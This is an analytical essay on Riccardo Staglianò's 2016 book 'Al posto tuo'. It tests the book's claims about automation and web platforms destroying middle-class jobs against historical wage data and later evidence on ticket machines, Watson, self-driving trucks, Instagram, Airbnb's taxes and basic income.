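# Riccardo Staglianò's "Al posto tuo" (2016): how the web and robots take human jobs

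## The author, the book and its argument

*Al posto tuo. Così web e robot ci stanno rubando il lavoro* ("In your place: how the web and robots are stealing our work") is a 2016 book of reportage by the Italian journalist Riccardo Staglianò. He argues that machines and web companies now destroy middle-class jobs faster than new ones appear, and that politics can still change the outcome. He fears what economists call technological unemployment, in which machines remove work faster than the economy creates new work. People who don't fear it usually point to compensation, the process by which the wealth that new machines produce creates jobs for the workers they displaced. Staglianò accepts that compensation worked in the past but thinks it has stopped working.

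### An enthusiast changes his mind

Staglianò, born in Viareggio in 1968, is a correspondent for *il Venerdì di Repubblica*, the weekly magazine of the newspaper *la Repubblica*. Before that he worked from New York for the monthly *Reset* and wrote for the *Corriere della Sera*, according to the biography in Festival della Mente's *That place is gone* (2016), the programme page for his talk on the book. He also taught new media at the Third University of Rome from 2000 to 2010.

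Staglianò tells a more personal version in the prologue, partly to explain why a book about robots has the web in its subtitle. In 1994 he was translating for *Reset* the column that Nicholas Negroponte, an early prophet of digital life, wrote for the American magazine *Wired*. Three years later he published *Circo Internet*, a small book whose subtitle ("critical manual for the new millennium") he now calls pretentious. He likes to think he was never too gullible, but he cheered for last-minute flights on Expedia, discounted books on Amazon, music from Napster, free newspapers and the first online university courses, and for a long time he saw only their good side. He says he owes most of his professional luck to having noticed the internet early.

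At some point he cannot date, he began to connect those bargains with the travel agencies and bookshops closing near his home, and with newspapers that were losing money. After reading about the subject, he was troubled by the winner-takes-all market, in which a single firm gains nearly all the customers and income. It also bothered him that the jobs wiped out by the web's economies of scale were mostly middle-class. His example of those economies is Instagram, with its thirteen employees. He had been applauding bargains that saved people money as consumers but harmed them as citizens.

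Staglianò's later books, all published by Einaudi, cover related subjects. *Lavoretti* (2018) is about the "odd jobs" of the gig economy, and *L'affittacamere del mondo* (2020) is about Airbnb. *Gigacapitalisti* followed in 2022. The Festival dell'Economia's profile *Riccardo Staglianò* lists *Hanno vinto i ricchi* (2024) and *Tassare i milionari* (2026) as his two most recent books.

### The book

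Einaudi published *Al posto tuo* in Turin in 2016. The book has 256 pages, according to Gosetti's (2018) review essay *Guardare "dentro" il lavoro*. Staglianò took about a dozen flights to write it and puts the distance, very roughly, at a hundred thousand kilometres or more. He opens at Rome's Termini station, a few hundred metres from his house, where self-service machines have replaced a third of the ticket windows. He chose Termini over Silicon Valley, the Nevada desert, Texas or New York because he wants Italian readers to understand that the American chapters are about them too. He expects the technology he saw in the United States to reach Italian hospitals and newsrooms after a delay, and he expects that delay to keep shrinking.

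The prologue, which outlines the thesis, is free to read on Einaudi's website. The chapters are openly available only through a few passages in reviews such as Gosetti's and the slides of a talk Staglianò gave on the book. The back-cover text is also public because IRPET, Tuscany's regional institute for economic planning, reprinted it in *Al posto tuo* (2016), its invitation to a presentation in Florence on 7 June 2016.

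### From the plough to the office

Staglianò bases his argument on a simple history. He tells it with some impatience, imagining readers sarcastically welcoming him to planet Earth for noticing that machines replace people. In the simplest case of compensation, a plough replaced a farm worker, who eventually found a job in a factory that existed because of the extra wealth ploughs had produced. When a machine later replaced him there, he could move into services, working in a shop, a call centre or an office.

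Staglianò argues that workers who lose manufacturing jobs can no longer count on moving into services. Machines used to do only the work of the arms, he writes, but now they also do that of the brain. Having replaced blue-collar workers in heavy labour that few people miss, they are replacing white-collar workers (office, service and professional staff) in jobs that people would gladly keep. An algorithm, for example, answers more calls than a human switchboard operator, and answers them better. He says the old professional elites are not safe either, listing doctors, lawyers, journalists, financial analysts and university professors. He borrows Apple's slogan "there's an app for that" and adds that tomorrow there will be one for everything else.

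Staglianò says this warning comes from the world's best economists, not from him, though he names none of them in the prologue.

Staglianò makes two different arguments without distinguishing between them. In the prologue, he emphasizes the range of work machines can do, arguing that it now includes the kind of work displaced people used to move into, leaving them nowhere to go. The back-cover text that IRPET reprinted emphasizes speed: machines "run too fast" and destroy more jobs than they can create. A slower rollout or a generous enough safety net might help people move into the new jobs if the problem is speed, but if it is range, those jobs may never come, or may go to machines as well.

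The version about range also needs a step that is missing from the plough story. In that story, each wave of displaced workers moves to the next sector, so the story ends when machines enter the last one. Economists describe compensation differently. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, summarises a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which a new technology first displaces workers. Demand for labour then recovers, perhaps slowly, as productivity rises, firms invest more, and new tasks appear in which people have a comparative advantage over machines, meaning tasks where the machine's lead is smallest or absent. On that account, the arrival of software in offices stops compensation only if machines also take the new tasks, more or less as they appear. Staglianò's remark about an app for everything else amounts to predicting this, but in the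 prologue he gives no argument for it.

The back cover's line that people seem more expensive as machines get cheaper comes closer to the real difficulty. People can nearly always undercut a machine at some wage, but that wage may be too low for anyone to live on. A society could therefore, in principle, have plenty of work left for humans and still be in serious trouble.

### Why losing work matters

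Staglianò worries about the loss of identity as well as income. He writes that work is a means of support but above all the source of an identity. Citing the researcher Cristobal Young, he says that losing it does more social harm than divorce, and he adds that few other events can so divide a community. He takes his picture of a society where most people have no work from *Player Piano*, Kurt Vonnegut's first novel, in which a supercomputer makes all the decisions, the engineers serve it, and everyone else sits at home killing time. If Staglianò is right about identity, replacing lost wages would repair only part of the damage. His case also does not depend on mass poverty, since he would still consider a rich country a failure if most people had nothing to do.

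Staglianò calls the book a lover's criticism of a formidable technology and says he remains substantially an enthusiast. He thinks stopping the technology would be neither possible nor desirable, but he wants people to take back control of it. He grants that the web and robots destabilize people's lives, but says that, unlike earthquakes, they will bring collapse only if everyone keeps treating this progress as beyond question and control. According to the back cover, the outcome is avoidable if people take "radical countermeasures".

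### "We are still here"

After the book came out, Staglianò presented it at festivals and conferences. In the prologue to his next book, *Lavoretti*, Staglianò (2018) writes that the objections he met there fell into two broad groups. One concerned full employment in the United States. The other was the older argument that technology has been taking jobs since the first industrial revolution, yet we all still eat, drink and enjoy ourselves.

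He says he dealt with that at length in the 250-odd pages of *Al posto tuo*, and offers only what he calls a reckless summary. The new thing is a combination. Machine learning, a technique that lets software improve by itself from examples, has met big data, the unprecedented mass of information that people generate through everything they do online. His example is Google Translate, which went from ridiculous to surprisingly accurate after taking in billions of pages by the European Union's official translators. He then calls some witnesses whom nobody could take for Luddites. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, expects the internet to bring more pain than happiness over thirty years, and Bill Gates wants to tax the robots. (Entrepreneurs are not obviously good forecasters of employment, but Staglianò uses them only to show that the question deserves a hearing.)

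Staglianò's last argument is a historical reply to people who cite steam looms to play down the danger. Drawing on Gregory Clark, an economic historian at the University of California, Davis, he says that wages fell after 1770 and took sixty to seventy years to start growing again.

In February 2017 the economist Tyler Cowen credited Clark with almost the same figure in a column that he excerpted on his blog, Marginal Revolution (2017). Cowen wrote that real wages in England may have fallen by about 10 per cent from 1770 to 1810, and that workers waited 60 to 70 years after industrialisation began for sustained gains. Staglianò may have found the figure there. But Cowen dates the start of industrialisation to around 1760, which would put the recovery in the 1820s, while counting from 1770 pushes it into the 1830s.

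Clark is an odd source for this, because he is the optimist in the long debate over British wages. Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, found no trend in real wages before 1800, which allows for a dip but hardly for a long decline. Clark (2009), in *The Macroeconomic Aggregates for England, 1209-2008*, found that from the Industrial Revolution onwards real wages grew faster than output per person, and that unskilled workers gained the most. Crafts puts the rise in Clark's series at 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840. If wages in 1810 were still 10 per cent below their 1770 level, most of that rise must have come between 1810 and 1840, and growth must have been well under way before the 1830s. This arithmetic is rough, since the two figures may come from different versions of the series, but it fits poorly with a wait of sixty to seventy years from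 1770.

Staglianò would have done better to cite Clark's opponents. In *Pessimism Perpetuated*, Feinstein calculated that the average working-class family's living standard improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Allen, in *Pessimism preserved*, rebuilt the price index from what he judged the best parts of Feinstein's and Clark's, and reached a result close to Feinstein's. In *Engel's pause*, Allen argues that real wages stagnated through the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew and the rate of profit doubled. Wages caught up with productivity growth only after the middle of the century, a longer delay than Staglianò describes.

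Even in these figures, wages rose slowly rather than fell. Using Allen's own earnings series, Crafts finds that earnings were 11.6 per cent higher in 1820 than in 1770. Output per worker rose by only 15.9 per cent, so employers had little extra gain to keep. Historians still disagree about how much wages rose. Humphries and Weisdorf, in *Unreal wages?*, studied workers on yearly contracts and concluded that the older series, which rely on day wages, understate incomes during the Industrial Revolution. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their data or Clark's. DeLong (2023), in *The Hinge of Human History*, sets two accounts side by side. In one, industrial growth only kept London workers at their 1730 standard of living. In the other, Clark's, English real wages by the 1860s were about 50 per cent higher than those of earlier workers.

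Staglianò presents the slow growth as an effect of machines, so its cause matters as much as its dates. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, attribute the stagnation to rapid population growth, which pushed wages down. Crafts' figures are consistent with this explanation. The population grew by about 0.36 per cent a year between 1700 and 1770 and by 1.13 per cent a year over the following half-century. He estimates that in earlier times the additional people would have cut real wages by about a quarter. He also finds that labour's share of national income hardly changed, whereas Allen estimates that it fell from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 44.4 per cent in 1860. If Crafts is right, the Industrial Revolution is a poor example of machines taking income from workers as a whole.

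It may still be a good example of machines ruining particular workers, since national averages can hide the collapse of a trade. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) recounts the historian E.P. Thompson's argument that the factory system did not improve the lives of workers in the industries that were innovating, including cotton. So a modest version of Staglianò's reply holds. "It worked out in the end" is little comfort to someone whose working life passes before things improve, and he is right to put that to politicians.

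But this shows only that the recovery was slow. A country whose population was growing three times as fast as before, while wages rose slowly, was not running out of work. Staglianò's only support for the larger claim, that this time the jobs will not come back, is the other half of his reply, about machine learning. His example of Google Translate shows software learning to do a skilled job, but it doesn't show what the translators will do next or what people will do with the money they save on translation.

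## Machines that replace workers: ticket windows, hospitals, newsrooms and trucks

### The ticket clerks at Termini

Staglianò's first example of a replaced worker is the railway ticket clerk. Rome's Termini station once had twenty-four ticket windows. On the late-summer Sunday morning he describes in the prologue, sixteen were left, still with queues, and about a dozen self-service machines had replaced the other eight. Many more stood around the hall and on the way to the platforms. Trenitalia, the state-owned train operator, told him there were 104 machines. It gave him no date for the change but spoke of a path towards "new and disintermediated" methods.

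Staglianò asked what had happened to the missing clerks. Trenitalia told him that staff had left their glass booths and offices to work directly with customers. An official of the CGIL, Italy's largest trade union confederation, told him that the clerks had retired and nobody had replaced them, though he acknowledges that the official also thought there were only a quarter of the actual number of machines.

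Both answers may be partly true. If clerks retire and aren't replaced, the company lays no one off, but jobs that younger people might have taken still disappear.

According to Staglianò, a ticket machine sells about 500 tickets a day on average and costs "some tens of thousands of euros", maintenance included. A clerk sells about 200 in a shift and costs at least twice as much every year. He asks readers which they would bet on if saving money were all that mattered. He later used the 500 and 200 figures as one of the ten numbers in the slides for his talk.

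He doesn't work out the cost of selling a ticket, but his figures allow a rough illustration. If a machine costs €30,000 and runs 365 days a year, it would sell 182,500 tickets in its first year, at a cost of about €0.16 each. A clerk who costs €60,000 and works 220 shifts would sell 44,000, at about €1.36 each, or roughly eight times as much. The gap would grow after the first year, because the railway has already bought the machine but still has to pay the clerk.

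If the clerk works an eight-hour shift and passengers can use the machine for twenty hours a day, both sell 25 tickets an hour. On these assumptions, the machine's advantage is that it runs for longer each day, with no days off, and costs half as much.

The calculation leaves out the part of the clerk's work that passengers now do unpaid. It also counts all tickets the same, although a clerk can sort out a complicated journey or a refund while a machine mostly handles simple sales. Staglianò saw a sign of this at Termini, where young girls hoping for tips hovered around the machines and offered confused tourists the help that used to come with the ticket.

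If all 104 machines sold 500 tickets a day, they would sell 52,000 in total, while the original twenty-four windows, with two shifts each, would have sold 9,600. So either the machines sold far more tickets than the clerks had, or Trenitalia's average doesn't hold for every machine in the station. Demand is also limited, so one more machine would mostly take sales from the others. The €0.16 is an average, and the last machine a station installs may cost much more per additional ticket.

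None of this protects the clerk's job, because once the machines are in place, the railway saves a whole salary for each window it closes, whatever a machine ticket costs. Staglianò tells readers that choosing the machine over the woman in the light blue shirt is therefore not neutral. Despite what he calls vehement reassurances, he predicts that Trenitalia will soon realise, if it hasn't already, that it doesn't need all these people to sell tickets, and will start laying off the surplus.

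### Trenitalia since 2016

Ten years later, Trenitalia still has ticket clerks, though selling tickets is a shrinking part of their work. Regione Lazio's *Piano di intervento vendita ed informazioni*, the 2025-2027 sales plan under Trenitalia's contract with the region around Rome, lists 18 station ticket offices and 159 ticket machines at the start of 2025 and describes a steady shift from physical to digital sales since 2018. So the machines that took customers from the clerks now compete with phones. Trenitalia also planned to let passengers in Lazio pay by tapping a bank card at the start and end of a journey, without buying a ticket.

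The company wants its ticket offices to become places where passengers get help, and has trained sales staff to assist travellers when trains break down or run late. At Termini it has opened new staffed desks for ticket changes and information, according to a company press release published by Ferrovie.it, *A Roma Termini arrivano i nuovi FrecciaPoint di Trenitalia* (2025). The desks can have ticket machines built into their outer walls, which shortens the queue at the desk. This looks much like what Trenitalia told Staglianò about clerks leaving their booths.

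The staff figures Trenitalia gave parliament in November 2024 do not show how many clerks made that move. In *Audizione Amministratore Delegato Trenitalia Ing. Luigi Corradi*, chief executive Luigi Corradi (2024) put the total at 24,800 employees, including more than 5,800 conductors and more than 6,000 drivers. He mentioned the ticket and assistance staff but did not say how many there were.

In June 2025 Trenitalia put ticket sales and assistance under a single division, the transport union Uiltrasporti (2025) reported. Three months later the union asked the company for complete staff figures and a hiring plan to replace departing staff (Uiltrasporti, *Trenitalia*, 2025). In November the unions complained that employees in some areas had to do both sales and assistance in one shift, sometimes in places far apart, which they took as proof of structural staff shortages (Uiltrasporti, *Incontro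 con Trenitalia*, 2025). Trenitalia was planning to bring in agency workers for the summer of 2026 and the Winter Olympics.

In October 2026 four unions called a 24-hour strike by Trenitalia's customer staff in Bologna, Reggio Emilia and Rimini. Altarimini's *Sciopero Trenitalia il 28 e 29 ottobre* (2026) warned travellers that ticket windows there might not be fully staffed, but said that trains would run normally. A strike by drivers would have stopped the trains. The clerks have much less bargaining power than they once would have had, because passengers no longer have to buy tickets from them.

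This record shows little sign of the layoffs Staglianò describes. The unions complain of too few staff, and they would surely have spoken up about mass dismissals. Their complaints better fit the CGIL official's account, in which people leave and the company doesn't replace all of them. But without a count of clerks in 2016 and now, nobody can say how many jobs disappeared this way.

### Watson, the "robot-oncologist"

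Staglianò calls the ticket machine at Termini one of the most simple-minded of its kind. His more worrying example is Watson, the IBM computer that became famous for winning the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. IBM developed a version for cancer treatment with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York. Staglianò calls this version the "robot-oncologist" and expects it to reach Italian wards.

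Doctors entered a patient's details into Watson for Oncology and got back a ranked list of treatments. The program marked each one green (recommended), yellow (worth exploring) or red (not recommended), taking into account the patient's other illnesses and any reason to avoid a drug. Fortune (2016) covered a demonstration where a speaker said about 100 hospitals were using it, so it was plausible when the book came out that its use would spread.

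The health news site STAT investigated Watson, and Scientific American carried its findings in *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. IBM had suggested that Watson could find new approaches to cancer by sifting masses of data. STAT found that it created no new knowledge, and that a couple of dozen Sloan Kettering doctors were entering their own recommendations. The article compares Watson to the Mechanical Turk, the eighteenth-century chess automaton with a person hidden inside.

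If that is right, Watson was a way of sending the opinions of one hospital's doctors to other hospitals, and it was never close to replacing oncologists in the sense Staglianò had in mind. It could still have reduced demand for specialists elsewhere, but someone at Sloan Kettering would have had to keep the opinions up to date.

The advice was also unreliable. In *IBM Watson Reportedly Recommended Cancer Treatments That Were 'Unsafe and Incorrect'*, Brown reported on internal IBM presentations from the summer of 2017 that STAT had obtained. According to the presentations, medical experts working with IBM had found multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect recommendations. IBM later gave up on the wider business, agreeing in January 2022 to sell the data and analytics assets of Watson Health, the division responsible for the cancer program, to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

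Staglianò largely fell for the marketing of Watson, but Watson failed for reasons that don't apply to every machine that might do a doctor's work. In a discussion titled *IBM Watson* on the mailing list of Nexa, a research centre in Turin, one contributor blamed twenty-year-old technology that had since been made obsolete by deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses many-layered networks. Today's language models are based on deep learning, and nobody has to enter their answers separately for each type of cancer.

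### Software that writes the news

Staglianò expects the "software-journalist" made by Narrative Science, a Chicago company, to enter his own trade. Kris Hammond and Larry Birnbaum founded the company based on research at Northwestern University. Blitz Quotidiano reported that an early customer, the American sports broadcaster Big Ten Network, used the software for basketball and football updates. *Forbes* used the company's program Quill for financial stories, according to the Italian media magazine Prima Comunicazione. Prima Comunicazione also describes a rival product, Wordsmith, that turned companies' quarterly results and baseball statistics into articles in a fraction of a second.

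All of these jobs begin with a table of numbers. A basketball game produces a score, a list of scorers and a record of who led and when, and a program can turn them into a few acceptable paragraphs. It can't phone the coach or write about an event that nobody has recorded as data. Journalists who wrote up results all day had reason to worry in 2016, but this software was less of a threat to most reporters, because the larger part of their work was collecting facts.

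Salesforce, an American business software company, bought Narrative Science in 2021 for its data-analysis subsidiary Tableau, where the same technique could explain charts to office workers. The product never became standard in newsrooms and left journalism, but newspapers kept publishing machine-written articles, as the figures below show.

### Robots without cages

Factories had used robots for decades, but Staglianò calls collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, "the truly great revolution". In a passage quoted in Gosetti's essay *Guardare "dentro" il lavoro*, Staglianò explains that factories used to keep robots in separate areas, behind plexiglass, because machines that moved car bodies could injure workers. Robots now work outside these enclosures because they have become less dangerous. Gosetti describes one at an assembly station that stops at a light touch of the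 hand and learns to recognise an approaching person.

The cage limited what a factory could automate, because a robot behind a barrier had to take over an entire step of production. A robot that can work beside a person can take over part of a step and leave the rest to them. This opens much more factory work to machines, but it is less like replacement, at least at first, because the worker is still there. Whether the factory needs fewer workers depends on how much more each one produces and how much more the factory can sell.

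In his talk, Staglianò used a starker case that came too late for the book. On one slide, he cited the *South China Morning Post* of May 2016 for 60,000 layoffs at a single factory belonging to Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones. He didn't specify on the slide what kind of robots were involved, and we can learn little from a mass layoff about machines designed to work beside people.

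Collaborative robots have since become common but have not replaced traditional ones. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted about 541,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2023, and roughly one in ten was collaborative. "The truly great revolution" was therefore slow in coming at best.

### Trucks and 3.5 million drivers

Staglianò's largest number was for self-driving trucks. He wrote that automation in road haulage would put 3.5 million people out of work, according to *Anche i robot vogliono il reddito di base* (Ciccarelli, 2016), a review essay that discusses the book. He opened his talk with the same figure, followed by 5.2 million, without labeling either. Both match figures from the American Trucking Associations, an industry group, that circulated widely at the time. The group counted 3.5 million truck drivers in the United States and another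 5.2 million people who worked in trucking but didn't drive.

If that is the source, 3.5 million was the number of drivers. Using it as a forecast of job losses assumes that every driver will lose their job, including those who make local deliveries, unload goods or drive on building sites. The figure is useful as an upper limit, but it doesn't show how many jobs will go, or when.

Ciccarelli called such forecasts suggestive but still to be verified. He also argued that even if many skilled jobs disappeared, automation would require other kinds of work, though he expected these new jobs to be few, badly paid and unprotected. His objection therefore gives optimists little support, since a driver who moved into one of these jobs would still be worse off.

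The technology of the time was far from replacing drivers. In May 2015 the German manufacturer Daimler Trucks (2015) announced that its Freightliner Inspiration had become the first self-driving truck licensed for public roads, in Nevada. Staglianò may have had this truck in mind when he mentioned the Nevada desert. The Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP explained that it could control its speed, brake and avoid collisions on highways, but that someone had to stay at the wheel. In its early research, Daimler presented the system as a way to make drivers less tired.

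At a trade show in January 2019, Daimler Trucks (2019) promised to invest half a billion euros and to deliver highly automated trucks within a decade. It was aiming for Level 4 automation, in which a vehicle drives itself without human help under set conditions, such as certain roads or weather.

Another company, the American self-driving developer Aurora, was the first to do this on a commercial route. In spring 2025 it began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, though the software still did the driving. By that autumn its trucks had covered about 100,000 miles on their own, roughly what one American long-haul driver covers in a year. Aurora planned to expand to hundreds of trucks during 2026, but even a thousand would be very few compared with 3.5 million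 drivers.

Trucks now drive themselves, and Staglianò was right to take them seriously when they still needed a person in the cab. The unemployment he linked to them has not followed on anything like that scale. A haulage company can't replace its drivers with software alone, because it also needs new trucks, approved routes and someone to handle the load at each end.

### Professional work in 2026

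Software spreads faster than trucks, and it has improved at professional work far more than Watson's failure suggests. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a Microsoft team led by Harsha Nori tested AI on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system started with a short description of the patient, then chose which questions to ask and which tests to order before it settled on a diagnosis. IBM had advertised this kind of reasoning, but Watson could not do it. At its most accurate setting, the new system was right 85.5 per cent of the time, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20 per cent. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the doctors had to work without colleagues, reference books or search engines.

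In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Jenna Russell and colleagues ran detection software on 186,000 articles from about 1,500 newspapers. They estimated that AI had written about 9 per cent of new articles, in whole or in part. Of 100 flagged articles they checked by hand, only five disclosed the use of AI. Detectors make mistakes, but the estimate is large enough to show that software-written news is no longer confined to match reports and quarterly earnings. Staglianò imagined newspapers installing a robot reporter from Chicago, but existing staff could use a chatbot instead.

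The broadest measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It estimates how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put that length at up to 27 hours for publicly available models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 it was about an hour. Most of the tasks involve software, so the result doesn't apply directly to a hospital or a newsroom, and at a success rate of one half, a person still has to check much of the work.

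Staglianò's claim that machines can now do the work of the brain has therefore held up much better than the products he chose to illustrate it. His further claim, that employers will replace people with these machines, needs evidence about employment. Nori's team measured diagnoses, Russell's team measured articles and METR measured tasks, but none of them counted the doctors, journalists or programmers still in work.

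## Web platforms: few employees, unpaid users and basic income

### Why the subtitle blames the web

Unlike a robot, a website can put people out of work without doing their jobs, by drawing customers away from the firms that employed them. Staglianò complains in the prologue that the web lets a company serve an enormous public with hardly any staff. It also lets one teacher hold a class of 100,000 students.

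Software costs about the same to write whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million, and each extra user adds very little cost. The company with the most users therefore has the lowest cost per user and the most money for improvements. If it runs a social network, it also has the people newcomers want to find. Such markets tend to end up with one large winner. Staglianò's example is Google, which he says controls more than 90 per cent of searches, leaving little for its rivals. He sees the same pattern in very many online businesses, and thinks it has worsened inequality in a way that few people have investigated.

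Google's share of searches doesn't show that anyone lost a job, since few people ever earned a living by answering the questions people type into it. The damage to jobs is clearer in journalism, where newspapers lost advertising to Google and, with it, the revenue that paid journalists' salaries. This fits Staglianò's claim that the lost jobs were mainly middle-class, though he doesn't say in the prologue how many there were.

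He also blames the habit of getting things for nothing. *Guardare "dentro" il lavoro* quotes him calling this one of the web's most subversive new ideas: goods that people had always paid for suddenly became gifts, or seemed to. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped to create virtual reality, told him that people like free music and then are scandalised when their friend in the orchestra runs out of money. They get excited about cheap prices online and then weep over another closed shop. Eventually, Lanier said, they will realise that they are squandering their own value.

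Each buyer is behaving sensibly, although Lanier makes them sound hypocritical. Someone who pays full price at the local bookshop gives up the discount and still doesn't save the shop. Asking consumers to be more virtuous is therefore a weak remedy, and Staglianò is right to look to politics instead. His argument is weaker on compensation, since a person who saves ten euros on a book will spend them on something else.

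### Instagram's thirteen employees

Staglianò wrongly writes that Instagram served 300 million users with 13 employees. It had 13 full-time employees and 30 million users when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2012, according to Fortune (2016). *Portraits of the 500* (Fairchild, 2014) reported that it had passed 200 million users by June 2014. It announced 300 million only that December, according to *Instagram leaves Twitter in the dust with 300 million active users* (Lorenzetti, 2014), and by then it was part of Facebook, a much larger company.

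Because of this mistake, Staglianò's figures imply that Instagram had 23 million users per employee in 2012, ten times the actual ratio of about 2.3 million. The actual ratio is still extraordinary, so his point still holds.

The comparison with Kodak is more of a problem. His slides put the 13 next to 140,000, which is roughly the number of people Kodak employed at its height. Lanier uses the same pair of numbers in the book *Who Owns the Future?*, in a passage quoted by Salon's *Jaron Lanier*, and asks where all those jobs went. Most of them can't have gone to Instagram, which started in 2010, when digital cameras had already ruined the film business. The two companies also did different things. Kodak manufactured film and cameras, while Instagram displayed pictures that people had taken with a phone. A fair count of the jobs in photography today would have to include some of the people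 who make phones and run mobile networks. (Many of them work in Asia, which is no comfort to a former Kodak employee in Rochester, New York.)

In a subtler version of the argument, Lanier told Salon that about as many people contribute to Instagram as once contributed to Kodak's system, but that contributors used to get salaries and pensions and now get informal benefits such as reputation. Reputation doesn't support anyone through illness or old age. For photography, the comparison confuses workers with customers, because Kodak's customers also took their own pictures, and paid to do it. The argument works much better for music. Lanier looked for musicians who made a living by promoting themselves online, found about 50 in hip-hop, and estimated that there were a few hundred in all of American music.

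The Princeton CITP blog post *Who Owns the Future?* rejects Lanier's claim that the internet caused the decline of the middle class, though its author had not yet read all of Lanier's book.

Staglianò gives a better measure elsewhere in the slides: 15 employees for every $10 million generated, against 47. He attributes these figures to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a Washington group that campaigns for local business. The comparison is probably between Amazon and ordinary shops. If so, each $10 million of sales that moves online removes 32 jobs from retailing. The figures leave out work that reappears in other firms, such as delivery companies.

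Thirteen is too low a count of the work that goes with a platform, and platforms have published their own estimates of such work. Airbnb (2017), citing a study by the consultancy Asterès, said it had supported 30,600 jobs in France in 2016, notably in leisure and restaurants. Airbnb had an obvious interest in a high estimate. The figure also has to be reduced by the jobs that tourists would have supported anyway by staying in hotels, and by the jobs that hotels lost, so it is almost certainly higher than the number of jobs Airbnb added.

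### Work paid in visibility

Staglianò's book also covers Lanier's unpaid contributors. Ciccarelli quotes Staglianò as writing that paying people little or nothing is no longer taboo in the intellectual professions. The unspoken offer is that their names will circulate and the money will come later, provided they live long enough to receive it.

The book also includes a statement by Laurel Ptak, a New York curator who started a campaign called Wages for Facebook. Ciccarelli's review misspells her name as "Prak". The campaign's manifesto calls friendship on the site unwaged work, because Facebook profits from every like, chat and tag. Dissent's *Wages for Facebook* explains that Ptak adapted a text by Silvia Federici, *Wages Against Housework*. Federici and other feminists from Italy, Britain, France and the United States founded the International Feminist Collective in Padua in 1972. They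 argued that people did not see housework as work because it was unpaid, so women could not struggle against it. Ptak noticed that about 80 per cent of Federici's text still made sense with "Facebook" in place of "housework".

Ptak thinks the feminists knew their demand was impossible and made it to change how people thought, and she has a similar aim. The Nation's *Should Facebook Pay Its Users?* quotes a line from the manifesto saying that asking for money is the first step towards refusing to do the work.

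Taken literally, the claim for pay would bring each user very little. In 2013 Facebook had revenue of $7.9 billion, by Fairchild's figure, and roughly 1.2 billion users. If it had given them all of that revenue, each would have received between six and seven dollars for the year.

When Ptak first presented the manifesto, a young woman in the audience objected that people contribute to their own social presence, not to Facebook. This seems right for posts among friends, which hardly anyone ever had a paid job writing. But an editor who can get an article for nothing has less reason to pay for the next one. Staglianò's argument about jobs depends on these unpaid articles. Ptak's campaign adds little to that argument, though it helps explain where Facebook's profits come from.

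### What Airbnb paid in France

If a few companies collect most of the gains, a government could in principle tax them and use the money to help everyone else. Staglianò's slides suggest that taxing them was going badly. One of his ten numbers is €69,168, the tax Airbnb paid in France in 2015, which he shows under the figures €481 million and €65 million.

The tax figure is correct. The Irish Times' *Airbnb paid just €70,000 in tax in France in 2015 claims paper* gives the same amount, on declared revenue of €4.96 million. The Local explains that a French subsidiary that only did marketing paid this amount in corporation tax. Customers in France paid two other Airbnb companies, in Ireland and the United Kingdom, and the arrangement was legal.

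The larger figures need more care. The €481 million was money that went to French hosts between September 2014 and August 2015, according to *Airbnb has paid less than 70,000 euros in taxes in France* (2016), a translated article from *Le Figaro*. It never belonged to Airbnb, which pointed out that hosts owed tax on it themselves. The €65 million is an estimate of Airbnb's fees, at an average of 12 per cent. (Twelve per cent of €481 million is only €58 million. The sum comes out right if guests paid about €546 million and the hosts' share was the remaining 88 per cent.)

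The same article puts the subsidiary's profit at €166,373, so it paid about 42 per cent of that in tax. The rate was not low, but France could tax very little profit because nearly all the fees went to companies abroad. These figures are not enough to calculate how much tax France lost, since corporation tax applies to profit and the €65 million is revenue.

In *Lavoretti*, Staglianò warns that if platform owners keep avoiding tax, the welfare state will eventually collapse. Any new benefit for people without work would be hard to fund for the same reason.

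### Basic income and the robot tax

The new benefit most people propose is a basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without a work requirement. Ciccarelli writes that Staglianò describes several versions in the book, and quotes him on the one popular in Silicon Valley. Staglianò says people there like the idea as long as Silicon Valley doesn't have to pay for it. Its libertarians would ideally abolish all federal economic aid and turn the money into cheques for individuals.

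Funding a basic income from existing welfare spending needs no new taxes, but the poor would pay for it. Suppose a government spends €10,000 a year on each person in the poorest tenth of the population. If it divides the same money equally among everyone, each person gets €1,000, and the poorest lose nine-tenths of their support.

Ciccarelli contrasts this with two other versions. The British economist Anthony Atkinson tied the payment to taking part in society, which could mean having a job, studying, caring for someone or volunteering. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs wants a universal payment at European level, without that condition, to free people from having to accept badly paid work. Since Staglianò thinks losing work means losing an identity, Atkinson's version should suit him better, because it recognises people for doing something useful. But officials would have to decide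 what counts as useful and check that people were doing it. Van Parijs's version would avoid these checks and give workers more bargaining power, but it would leave them to find an identity for themselves.

Either version would cost a great deal. In *Lavoretti*, Staglianò mentions one possible source of money, Bill Gates's proposal to tax the robots that replace people in factories and offices. The reasoning is that the state collects income tax and social contributions on a worker's wage but not on a machine's work, so automation reduces revenue just as more people need help. A robot tax would recover some of that revenue and slow the pace of automation.

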